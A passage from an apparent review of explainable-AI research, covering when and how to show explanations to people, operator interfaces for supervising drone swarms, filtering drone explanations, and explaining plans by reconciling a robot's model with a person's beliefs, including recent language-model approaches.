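Experiments on other tasks have since compared the two timings. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people to make decisions about nutrition. In one experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before choosing, and in another, they chose first. Both arrangements led to better decisions while the help was available, but people learned nothing measurable from either. In a third experiment, participants saw only an explanation, such as the fact that avocados contain a lot of fat, and had to decide for themselves. They made better decisions and also learned.

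Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, compared the timings within a single experiment. They assigned 628 people to five versions of a task about recommending exercise:

- no help from an AI
- a one-sided explanation, which justified the AI's choice without comparing it with another
- a contrastive explanation, which compared the AI's choice with the one a typical person was likely to make
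- a contrastive explanation that used a random alternative
- a contrastive explanation shown after the participant's initial decision, which compared the AI's choice with the participant's own

Showing the contrastive explanation before or after the initial decision made no significant difference to accuracy or learning, but people felt more competent and more in control when they saw the explanation first. People whose explanations compared the AI's choice with a likely human choice improved their own skill significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate.

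These results are evidence that timing was not the main reason for COGLE's small effect on learning. They are less informative about the joint decisions that Stefik and colleagues had in mind, because choosing an exercise is much simpler than comparing two flights over mountains. Buçinca and colleagues also measured learning only over a short period.

An explanation shown before a decision can also do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), some participants saw only an AI's prediction before responding, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. Those who saw explanations relied on the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so their decisions were no more accurate overall. This analysis was exploratory, but a person and an AI choosing a drone together would need to avoid the same overreliance.

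Turek's summary appears to conflict with this, since it reports that explanations were more helpful when an AI was incorrect. Part of the difference may be whether users can check the explanation. A user can compare a risk marked on COGLE's map with the terrain and notice that a recommended route passes too close to a cliff, while a persuasive paragraph may offer nothing to check. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested that difference directly.

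Showing the explanation only after a first choice also has a weakness. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made a decision, saw an AI's suggestion and then decided again. They spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. So a COGLE user who picked the right drone for the wrong reason might skim the explanation that would have corrected their reasoning.

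### Showing where two agents differ

If content matters more than timing, a comparison of two drones should concentrate on situations where they would act differently. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) developed a way to find such situations for any two agents that assign a numerical value to each possible action. Their program runs both agents through the same simulation. One agent leads, and at each step the program checks what the other would do. When the two disagree, the program lets the second agent act for a few steps, records what happens, and then returns it to the point where they disagreed. The agents later swap roles.

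The program ranks the disagreements by how much the outcomes differ in quality. For each final position, it adds up the two agents' estimates of how good that position is, then takes the difference between the two totals. This filters out disagreements that hardly matter, such as passing a car on the left or the right and ending up in the same place. The user then watches the most important disagreements, with both agents on screen at once.

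Amitai and Amir found that people were significantly more accurate at identifying the better agent with these summaries than with separate summaries of each agent's most important moments. Participants watched agents playing the video game Frogger or driving on a simulated motorway. However, the program relies on the agents' own estimates, so it may rank a dangerous disagreement as unimportant if both agents wrongly rate a position as safe.

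Their question was also easier than COGLE's, because one agent was better overall and people only had to identify it. Even then, similar agents can be hard to tell apart. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), people ranked three robots. With the simpler of two methods for generating summaries, 80% agreed that the worst robot was easy to distinguish from the middle one, but only 35% agreed that the middle one was easy to distinguish from the best.

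Which drone is better depends on the mission, so COGLE's users need a mental model that they can apply to new terrain. The small effect in the user study is evidence that reading explanations after each choice is not enough to build one. Gajos and Mamykina's third experiment suggests training people by showing them the risks and competencies without a recommendation and having them work out which drone to send. Nobody appears to have tried this with drones or measured whether the skill lasts for months.

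During a real mission, there may be no reason to make the person do all that work. Both drones may also lack a competency that the mission requires, so that even the better one is unsatisfactory. Stefik and colleagues built a proof of concept that automatically combines knowledge from several imperfect AIs, and it found better solutions than the individual AIs found alone. With such a system, an operator would have to judge a plan that none of the original drones had produced, so being able to check the plan might be more useful than knowing each drone's habits.

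## Keeping one person informed about many drones

One operator can supervise several drones only if the drones fly themselves most of the time. The operator has to notice when a drone does something unexpected, decide whether the action is right, and step in if it is not. Explanations can help with all three tasks, but if four drones display them at once, the operator may miss some or stop watching the video to read them all. COGLE's users compared two drones before a mission, whereas an operator running a search has to follow several flights as they happen.

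Experiments on how much to tell someone overseeing many drones have produced conflicting results. In a test of an interface for emergency searches, people who saw shorter explanations understood more of what the drones were doing. In an experiment on planning missions for several unmanned vehicles, people performed better when the software disclosed more, and their workload did not rise.

### An interface for emergency searches

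Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, worked with DroneResponse, a system for emergency responders such as firefighters. Its screen has a map of the drones' flight paths on the left and a panel with each drone's status and live video on the right. Each drone has its own colour. The drones change their behaviour without asking in four kinds of situation:

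- When a drone's camera detects mist, rain or snow, the drone flies lower and slower so that its software can still recognise people.
- When the software detects a person, the drone stops searching and follows them.
- When the battery runs low or the signal fails, the drone returns to its launch point or lands at the nearest landing pad.
- When a no-fly zone or an obstacle is in the way, the drone takes another route or asks the operator for help.

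MIRIAM gives most of its explanations when an operator asks for them. DroneResponse displays them unprompted, because operators have little time to ask questions during a search. In the first version, a label beside the drone named the event, and a larger box gave the drone's response, the reason for it and the resulting changes in speed and height. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of this version to 26 students from a course on drone software. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all.

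The researchers then changed the design in four ways:

- **Information clustering:** The explanation box now includes the video frames behind the software's decision, so the operator can check it without looking elsewhere.
- **Uncertainty prioritisation:** The full box appears only when the software's confidence is below a set threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border in the side panel shows that the drone is acting on its own.
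- **Event-action pairs:** A short label beside the drone gives the event and the response together, such as mist and flying lower.
- **Failure avoidance:** When a drone needs manual control, its status changes and a controller icon blinks.

Prioritising uncertain decisions saves space, but the software can assign high confidence to a wrong decision. The operator then gets the least information about a decision that badly needs checking.

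### What people noticed

The main study used five recorded missions of about 90 seconds each. The researchers stopped each video after the drones had explained their behaviour and asked viewers what was going on. They analysed answers from 78 online workers without drone experience, who each watched one mission, and from seven drone pilots, developers and researchers, who watched all five.

In two of the missions, one drone correctly detected a person and began to follow them, while another reported mist that was not there. With short explanations, 64% of the online workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Much of the extra detail had little effect, since only a quarter of the people who saw it noticed that the drone's flight mode had changed from searching to tracking.

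This result is suggestive but weak. Each mission had about 16 online viewers on average, so a gap of 16 percentage points amounts to only a few people, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report no significance test for it.

Shorter explanations also did not make the task feel easier. Participants rated how demanding the task felt using a version of the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. The median score was 86.0 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones, compared with 66.0 and 72.5 in the two missions with a single event. These scores do not support Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's claim that the short labels lowered cognitive load.

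Workload may have depended more on where people had to look. In a fifth mission, two drones responded to events at the same time, but viewers could understand them without switching between the map and the video. The median for this mission was only 74.0, although both drones had also reported their situation correctly.

Participants often failed to notice when a drone was wrong. In one mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and followed it. Online workers who watched this mission correctly answered 23% of the questions about it on average, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experts also thought the object was a person.

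Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute these errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions despite contrary evidence, and conclude that the explanations made this bias worse. But nobody watched the missions without explanations, so the study cannot show this. The object may also have been hard to identify, since 10 of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising things in the video came from this mission.

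Having too little time to check was probably part of the problem. When only one event occurred, more than 80% of the online workers looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to. In the two missions that paired a real person with false mist, only about 20% reported looking at the video from both drones. The most common complaint across the study was that things happened too fast.

The researchers recommend showing less detail when several drones respond at once, and prioritising actions that are uncertain or could jeopardise the mission. A drone that may have found a victim should get more space than one that has slowed for mist. One expert thought the weather messages hardly mattered and could be confusing as alerts. The researchers also advise leaving out operational details, using icons and animation where possible, and directing operators to evidence they can check. For example,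 if a drone follows someone its software is unsure about, the explanation should prompt the operator to check the video. The researchers expect this to work better than a confidence score alone, but did not test it.

They also suggest a limit of four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four details on average, whatever the mission. This is only a rough guide, since it comes from what people remembered after a short video they could not pause or control. Someone who supervises drones every day might remember more.

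### Three levels of disclosure

The mission-planning experiment used the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. The model sorts the information software gives an operator into three levels, which correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The examples come from the same experiment.

| Level | What the software discloses | Example |
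|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | The search it recommends and the vehicle it would send |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | How speed, sensor coverage and each vehicle's abilities affected the recommendation |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts and how uncertain that is | A warning that fog may affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount |

An operator does not always need all three. Someone with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result (Bhaskara, 2017, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*).

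Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each person completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report, made the software's advice wrong, so participants had to decide when to reject it.

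As the software disclosed more, performance and trust rose and participants found the interface more usable. Their workload and response time did not increase. In Bhaskara's figures, most of the improvement in how often people accepted correct advice came from adding the software's reasoning, which raised the rate by 11%, to 87%. Adding uncertainty raised it only to 89%, which Bhaskara does not count as a real difference.

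According to Bhaskara, however, participants' trust ratings rose only when the software also disclosed its uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three military research projects, suggests this may be because disclosing uncertainty leads people to trust the software to identify its limits.

### When more information stops helping

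Later experiments only partly support the result. In a replication described in the 2018 review, Stowers and colleagues separated predictions from uncertainty. People again performed best when they saw all the information, and their workload did not rise, but they took significantly longer to respond. The delay may be acceptable when someone is planning a patrol, but it could be serious when a drone needs manual control to avoid a crash. The review also cites work by Helldin and colleagues on software that classifies targets. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved users' performance but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

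Extra information can also be harmful even when it is short. In another experiment in the review, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from software called RoboLeader. One group saw only a recommendation to change the route. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

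Seeing the reason alone made people less likely to accept bad recommendations and helped them choose better routes, without increasing their workload. People who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet they trusted the software more than people who saw the reason alone. The age was only a few characters long, but it was ambiguous because fog may or may not clear within an hour.

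A second RoboLeader experiment gave people information about both the original route and the alternative. Seeing the reasons did not clearly help, and people who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse with them. Explanations may help less when operators can already compare the options themselves.

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including those by Mercado's and Stowers's teams and the RoboLeader experiments. Showing the system's reasoning generally improved performance and mostly left workload unchanged, but disclosing the most information did not always produce the best results. The only study that measured situation awareness found that people understood a small supply-carrying robot better when they saw its reasoning and predictions. Adding information about its uncertainty did not improve their understanding further.

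Even the benefit of explaining the software's reasons may depend on the task. Daronnat (2022) tested six visual explanations with 180 people online. Those that described what the software was doing led to better performance, while those that gave its reasons increased trust. An operator might therefore prefer to see reasons even when a description would be more useful.

### Why the results differ

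The tasks in these experiments demanded different kinds of attention. Mercado's participants considered one set of recommendations at a time, and the extra information helped them decide whether to accept the first plan. In the drone search, two explanations appeared together, and people reading about one drone could miss what another was doing. The additional details, such as a drone's new speed, did not help anyone judge whether the mist was real.

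Time pressure probably increased the difference. The search videos kept playing until the researchers stopped them, and viewers could not rewind. Extra reading time slows the response in a planning task, as it did in Stowers's replication, but in a live search it can make the operator miss the next event.

Expertise explains less of the conflict. The mission-planning participants were college students, not experienced operators either. In the search study, six of the seven experts knew what both drones were doing when the explanations were short. With detailed explanations, five of the seven confirmed from the video that a person was there, but they were unsure about the reported mist. Seven people are too few to measure the effect of expertise, but their results don't suggest that experience makes detailed explanations easy to follow.

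The most plausible interpretation is that reasons help when they relate to a decision the operator is already making, but become a burden when they draw attention from another vehicle. A direct test would vary the amount of detail and the number of drones giving explanations at once.

A recent experiment fits this reading, although it involved ships. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect decision aid to avoid collisions in a simplified simulation. When the instructions before the task explained which factors the aid used, people followed its advice more often and performed better. This supports the claim that disclosure improves performance, but it is weaker evidence that disclosure adds no workload during a mission, because people read the explanation before they started. The experiment also suggests that operators could learn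 some of a drone's general rules in training, which would leave more of the screen for current information.

### Filtering what the operator sees

Another approach is to let each drone generate its explanations and then have a program decide which of them the operator should see. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, built such a system, called HAExA, for simulated drones that deliver packages in a city. It places a program called the assistant agent between the drones and the operator. The process has four steps:

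1. **Detecting a change.** Each drone's software keeps a set of beliefs, meaning its information about its surroundings, and a set of intentions, meaning what it has committed to do. It regularly compares the current sets with the previous ones. For beliefs, the change is ΔB = (B \ B_old) ∪ (B_old \ B), which contains every belief that the software has added or dropped. The drone generates an explanation only if the number of items in ΔB exceeds a threshold, or if its intentions have changed enough by the same kind of test.
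2. **Writing the explanation.** In a normal situation, the drone reports its next action and sometimes the reason, such as going to a charging station because its battery is low. A larger change counts as abnormal and leads to a contrastive explanation. Suppose a drone is on its way to collect package 1 when another drone delivers it. The first drone then reports that it is going to package 2 instead of package 1, because another drone has delivered package 1.
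3. **Checking it against the other reports.** The assistant agent receives the explanations from all the drones. It looks for conflicts between them, removes unnecessary information and adds facts that a single drone did not have. If the wider situation is abnormal, it can turn a normal explanation into a contrastive one.
4. **Filtering.** With a static filter, each drone gives its explanations a priority, and the assistant agent discards those below a fixed threshold. An adaptive filter responds to the number of explanations waiting. Above a low threshold, it shortens contrastive explanations by turning them into normal ones. Above a medium threshold, it reduces the number of explanations instead, and above a high threshold it does both.

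The adaptive filter saves reading time by shortening contrastive explanations, which are the longer kind in HAExA. But many explanations are likely to arrive together when several things have gone wrong, which is also when an operator most needs to know why a drone has abandoned its plan.

### Testing the filters

*Human-agent Explainability*, by Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, describes a first test in 2020 in which 27 technology students watched a simulation of delivery drones. Eleven students saw no explanations, eight saw every explanation and eight saw a filtered selection. Students who saw explanations rated their understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw none.

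The evidence for filtering was less clear. After a busy scene with ten drones, students who had seen every explanation were more likely to say there was too much detail than those who had seen a filtered set (median 3.5 against 2.5). But they also tended to agree more that watching once was enough to understand the simulation (median 4 against 3), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The test therefore does not show that filtering improved understanding.

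The 2021 study compared three versions, each with 30 volunteers. One group saw normal explanations with the static filter, another saw them with the adaptive filter, and the third saw both normal and contrastive explanations with the adaptive filter. All three groups watched the same videos, which ended with ten drones, 27 packages and nine abnormal events in just over 90 seconds.

The third version, the adaptive filter with contrastive explanations, did significantly better than the static filter on all six questions the researchers compared, which covered understanding, overload and detail. For example, participants rated their understanding of the simulation at an average of 4.23 out of 5 with the third version and 3.23 with the static filter. The adaptive filter without contrastive explanations beat the static filter on only three of the six questions. The two adaptive versions did not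 differ significantly on any question, so the results don't establish how much the contrastive explanations contributed.

Mualla and colleagues also asked people to estimate how many packages the drones had delivered and how many unexpected events had occurred. The correct answers were 30 and 12. The average answers were:

| Version | Packages delivered | Unexpected events |
|---|---|---|
| Static filter, normal explanations | 15.0 | 3.3 |
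| Adaptive filter, normal explanations | 20.1 | 6.1 |
| Adaptive filter, normal and contrastive explanations | 24.1 | 7.9 |

These answers are useful because they do not depend on how well people think they understood. But the researchers report no significance test for them, and a person can count unexpected events without knowing what caused them. Contrastive explanations also make such events easier to count because they state that a drone has changed its plan.

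None of the versions made ten drones easy to follow. When asked whether the final scene was not overwhelming, participants gave average scores of 1.67, 2.33 and 2.63 out of 5, in the same order as the table, all below the neutral point of 3. The versions did not differ reliably in how much participants trusted the system. Mualla and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to develop than one short session.

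The 2021 study had no group that saw every explanation, so it compared ways of filtering explanations but didn't show that filtering is better than showing them all. Participants only watched and never had to intervene. For someone supervising real drones, the greatest danger is that the filter discards a message that should have made them take control, and neither study tested how often that would happen.

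## Explaining a plan by correcting the listener's beliefs

HAExA's delivery drones select what to report by comparing their current beliefs with their earlier ones. Model reconciliation instead compares the machine's information with the listener's beliefs, and explains a plan by correcting the false beliefs that make it look wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed the method at Arizona State University in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They call the usual approach, in which a planner justifies its plan using only its own information, a "soliloquy". That may suit an engineer who knows the planner well, but an operator with an outdated map could follow the whole justification and still think another route is better.

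### Two models of the same task

The method assumes a planner that uses an explicit model of the task. The model contains the facts of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the conditions each action requires, its effects and its cost. C(π, M) is the total cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π does not reach the goal in that model. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M, and π is optimal in M when C(π, M) = C*(M).

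R is the robot's model of the task. H is the person's mental model of the robot, meaning what the person believes about its abilities, goal and surroundings, written in the planner's notation. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) point out in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that nobody has such notation in their head. H is therefore only the robot's approximation of what the person believes.

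The robot's plan π is optimal in R. An explanation is a set of changes, E, that makes the same plan optimal in the person's model too:

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Every change must agree with R, the model that the planner used, so the robot cannot invent a fact to make its plan look good. This helps make the explanation faithful, but its facts may still be false if the robot's information is wrong.

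An explanation that satisfies the equation answers "why this plan?" by ruling out every alternative. A contrastive explanation answers why the robot did not follow one particular plan, so the changes to the person's beliefs only have to show that the robot's plan works and costs less than that one.

### A drone that avoids the ridge

In an invented example, a drone has to cross a range of hills. The operator thinks the ridge route scores 5 and the valley route 8 on a combined measure of time and battery use, where lower is better, and so expects the drone to take the ridge. The drone's model includes a strong wind that raises the ridge's score to 12, so its planner chooses the valley. The operator also does not know that a landing pad beside a lake has closed.

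Telling the operator about the wind is enough. The ridge then costs 12 in the operator's model and the valley 8, so the valley is the best choice. The two models also differ on the closed landing pad, but neither route uses it, so the drone can leave it out.

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish explanations by what they guarantee:

- A **complete** explanation makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model. Kulesza's study of a music recommender used the word in a different sense.
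- A **minimally complete** explanation is the shortest one that does this. In the example, it is the wind alone.
- A **monotonic** explanation stays complete whatever other differences between the models the person later learns about. The shortest of these is minimally monotonic.

So far, an explanation that mentions only the wind is monotonic too. Now suppose the operator also wrongly believes that a flight ban, which has ended, still covers a third route past the lake. The lake route would cost 6, but the drone would have to change its battery at the landing pad, which has closed. The table shows what the operator would believe after hearing different facts.

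| What the operator has learned | Ridge | Valley | Lake | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | Banned | Ridge |
| Wind | 12 | 8 | Banned | Valley |
| Wind, end of the ban | 12 | 8 | 6 | Lake |
| Wind, closed pad | 12 | 8 | Banned | Valley |
| Wind, closed pad, end of the ban | 12 | 8 | Impossible | Valley |

At first, knowing about the wind is still enough to justify the valley route. But if the operator then hears from a colleague that the ban has ended, the lake route seems to cost only 6, and the drone's choice looks wrong again. The short explanation is therefore complete but not monotonic. The minimally monotonic explanation is that the ridge is windy and the landing pad has closed. It can leave out the ban, because once the operator knows the pad has closed, learning that the ban has ended can't make the lake route look possible.

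Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Someone who wonders why it tucks in its arm needs to hear only that moving requires this. If they later learn that moving also requires crouching, the plan will seem to lack a step unless they know that tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch. The monotonic explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. It does not include the original short explanation.

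### Finding the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program breaks both models into small statements, such as "crossing the ridge has a cost of 5" or "the landing pad is open". It starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. After each attempt, it finds the best plan in the corrected model, and it stops as soon as the robot's plan is optimal there. Because it tries smaller sets first, no shorter explanation can exist. This is a form of A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a set of options. To save time, the program first tries corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the plan the person would expect.

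The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and adds the person's false beliefs back. It looks for the largest set of these beliefs that the robot can leave uncorrected, meaning that the plan stays optimal whichever of them the person keeps or loses. In the drone example, the plan stays optimal when the belief in the flight ban is restored. Restoring the belief that the pad is open makes the lake route look best, and restoring the belief that the ridge is calm makes the ridge route look best, so the drone must correct both. When a set of beliefs makes the plan look suboptimal, the program can skip every larger set that contains it.

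Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning problems, creating the person's model by deleting random parts of the robot's. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations needed two or three corrections and monotonic ones needed three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five corrections, so they could leave out at most one.

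The searches can be slow. In four block-stacking problems with three differences, the program took between 2 and 19 seconds to find the shortest explanation. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* helps explain why by proving that a yes-or-no version of the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which places it among problems that computer scientists generally believe to be harder than those in NP. The program has to find a set of corrections under which no alternative plan is better. A faster, approximate search replaces the test for the cheapest plan with simpler checks, but it may return corrections under which another plan is still better.

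### Do people explain plans this way?

A 2018 follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A robot explores a damaged building while a commander outside works from an old map. Rubble has blocked some paths and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot's best route may look long or impossible to the commander.

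In one study, 22 people played the robot. Each saw the true map and the commander's map, and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. The researchers asked 12 of the participants to show that each route was correct and the best available. They mostly marked every difference between the maps, although the researchers had expected them to leave out irrelevant ones. The other 10 participants also had to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

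Few participants marked changes only along the robot's route. Those changes can show that the route works but not that it is the best, so this result supports the idea that an explanation should rule out the alternatives. The preference for telling the commander everything is weaker evidence against short explanations, because the maps differed in only a few places and participants had no time limit.

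The study can't show that people naturally explain plans by correcting beliefs, because the researchers told participants to annotate the map. Participants were also more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added written comparisons of the costs of different routes. Others left out facts that the commander could work out from a completed mission. For example, if the robot had driven through a corridor, the commander could infer that rubble wasn't blocking it.

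In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. They could also skip a map without penalty. The explanations listed every difference between the maps, only the differences along the robot's route, or the smallest complete set.

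People who asked for an explanation usually recognised the best routes when the explanation was complete, and noticed when an incomplete one had shown only that a route would work. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

But the study had no comparison group without explanations, and its accuracy figures exclude participants who did not ask for an explanation. After a complete explanation, the correct answer was also always "best possible", so a participant who just trusted the robot would have done well on those maps. The incomplete explanations only partly control for this. The results show that people can use map corrections to judge a route, but not how much the corrections improved their judgement.

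Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot's route already matched the commander's expectations and so, in theory, needed none. The penalty for a wrong answer may have made some people ask unnecessarily. When the route was worse than another according to the commander's map, about 40% of the time participants did not ask for an explanation. The researchers attribute these missed requests mainly to the limits of human reasoning, since a person who does not notice the better route has no reason to question the robot's.

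A robot can avoid explaining itself by always doing what the person expects, but this can raise the cost of its plan. In the study, routes that matched the commander's map had an average cost of 16. The robot's best routes averaged 5.5, but their shortest explanations averaged 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. In the drone example, the operator would need no explanation if the drone flew over the windy ridge, but the flight's cost would be 12 instead of 8.

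### When the person's beliefs are uncertain

The original method requires the robot to have the person's full model. This is reasonable for a rescue team whose members all start with the same building plan, but it is a much stronger assumption for a drone operator who may have read a weather forecast, spoken to a colleague or forgotten an earlier alert. If the drone's model of the operator wrongly includes knowledge of the wind, its explanation may leave out the fact the operator needs.

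Sreedharan and colleagues deal with this by considering a set of possible models. If the robot is unsure whether the person believes each of four facts, there are 16 possibilities. An explanation that works for all of them is called conformant. The program constructs two models rather than checking all 16 separately. Every uncertain fact makes plans easier to carry out in one model and harder in the other. If the robot's plan is optimal in the easy model, no alternative is better in any of the others. If the plan also works in the hard model, it works in all of them. With 16 possible models, finding a conformant explanation this way took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for finding an explanation for each model separately.

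A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that this could annoy people and reduce their trust, so they also let the robot ask questions. In one example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. If the commander knows, the robot has nothing left to explain. But each question also takes time, and an operator supervising several drones may have little to spare.

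*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) represents the person's model as a probability distribution, because a set of possibilities does not show which beliefs are likely. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) estimates such a distribution for a particular person from the arguments they exchange with the machine. The probability that the person believes a statement is the total probability of the situations in which the statement is true. If the situations in which the ridge is calm have a total probability of 70%, the person probably doesn't know about the wind.

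In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) train a simpler labelling model instead of using an explicit model of the person. The labelling model helps decide which information would resolve the person's confusion. Designers don't have to write down everything the person believes, but the robot then has no full account of those beliefs to check.

### Limited reasoning and different vocabularies

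The basic method also assumes that people can find the best plan once they have the right facts. The missed requests in the commander study suggest that they often can't, even on a small map. Sreedharan and colleagues propose relaxing the equation, so that an explanation succeeds if the robot's plan is nearly as good as the best plan in the person's model. Another option is to compare the robot's plan only with the few alternatives the person is most likely to think of.

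Optimality can be a problem for the machine as well. A drone's planner may have to handle hybrid systems, which combine separate choices, such as whether to land, with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning for hybrid systems is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. It also questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan. An operator may be satisfied to learn why the valley is better than the ridge, even if nobody can prove it is the best route.

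Explanations that work equally well in theory are not always equally good for people. In an earlier study that Sreedharan and colleagues cite, people preferred explanations about the effects of actions to other, logically equivalent explanations. Several explanations often tie for shortest, so a program that picks one at random could choose one that people find less useful.

The two models must also share a vocabulary. The planner might store the wind as a changed penalty for crossing a numbered stretch of airspace, which would mean nothing to an operator who thinks of "the ridge". Sreedharan and colleagues describe an extension for people whose model is a simplified version of the robot's. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) presents a method for explaining systems whose internal representation people cannot read. Users supply concepts, and the method builds a symbolic account in those terms to answer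 contrastive questions. User studies supported the usefulness of the explanations, but collecting the concepts takes work and the accuracy of the account can be uncertain. The vocabulary problem is hardest for planners that learn from data, because they may have no symbolic model.

### Using language models to estimate beliefs

A language model can interpret an ordinary question and match its words to the planner's terms, so recent work uses language models to infer what a person believes. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that the robot is always right. Their system stores the robot's knowledge as a set of facts. When the person interrupts, or does something the robot did not predict, a language model processes what the person says and identifies which fact is missing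 and who lacks it. The robot then either updates its own model or tells the person the missing fact and asks them to repeat it. Moorman and colleagues proposed testing this with people and a robot hosting a dinner party, but reported no results.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working system for a robotic arm on a wheelchair. It does not try to estimate everything the user believes. It looks only for the false belief behind a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model picks out the object and the action, and the program then checks for a mismatch in four steps:

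1. It checks whether the robot's database contains that kind of object. If not, the user has assumed that the robot can recognise something it can't.
2. It checks whether the action is already possible. If so, the robot tells the user that it can do it.
3. It checks whether the robot has located the object in the room. If not, the user has assumed that the robot can see it.
4. It checks whether an unmet condition is blocking the action, such as having to open a microwave first. If so, the robot names the condition. If not, it explains that it has not learned the action.

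A user who disagrees can correct the robot instead. For example, saying "But the microwave is open!" can make the robot update its own record. This would be useful for drones too, because an operator may have newer information about a landing pad than the drone does. But a mistaken operator could also put a false fact into the planner's model.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 78.8% of cases where an unmet condition blocked an action. Some errors came from the robot's internal names. For example, the database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. After the researchers added a dictionary of unusual terms, accuracy on unmet conditions rose to 92.4%.

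The same language model did considerably worse when it had only the camera image, the user's question and a general description of the robot. This is good evidence that the robot's own records matter, since plausible guesses from the image often missed the actual cause. But only 11 of the situations involved an unmet condition, and an author and a language model graded the answers. No user study has yet shown that the explanations help people.

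The system also depends on users asking a question that reveals their false belief. In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which uses language models to discuss plans, non-specialists often struggled to formulate questions. The paper proposes suggesting questions to users, but an operator who has not noticed anything odd about a drone's route may still never ask one.

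Language models can also predict how an explanation will affect what a listener does. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) used one to turn directions for crossing a map into guidance for a simulated traveller who could not see the whole map. They scored the directions by how efficient and reliable the traveller's path was. Across four experiments with 1,200 explanations and 24 maps, people judged higher-scoring directions more helpful and navigated better with them. A drone's software could use a similar simulation to choose between draft explanations. However, the experiments tested instructions for reaching a goal, not reasons for a machine's plan.

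Researchers disagree about whether language models can reliably track what another person believes. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many false-belief problems as six-year-olds. In one classic problem, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to work out what they think is inside. Critics suspected that the models had seen such problems in training. In one set of tests, models gave wrong answers when small changes, such as making the bag transparent, removed the false belief.

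Later work covered by the review traced many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. The models failed to infer that a person can see through a transparent bag, and many of the errors disappeared when the problem stated this explicitly. For a drone interface, the equivalent would be to record which warnings the operator has opened, instead of having a language model guess from the conversation. But an operator may open the wind warning without reading it, so asking them a short question before a high-stakes decision would be safer than relying on an estimate of what they know.

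## What cars tell the people inside them
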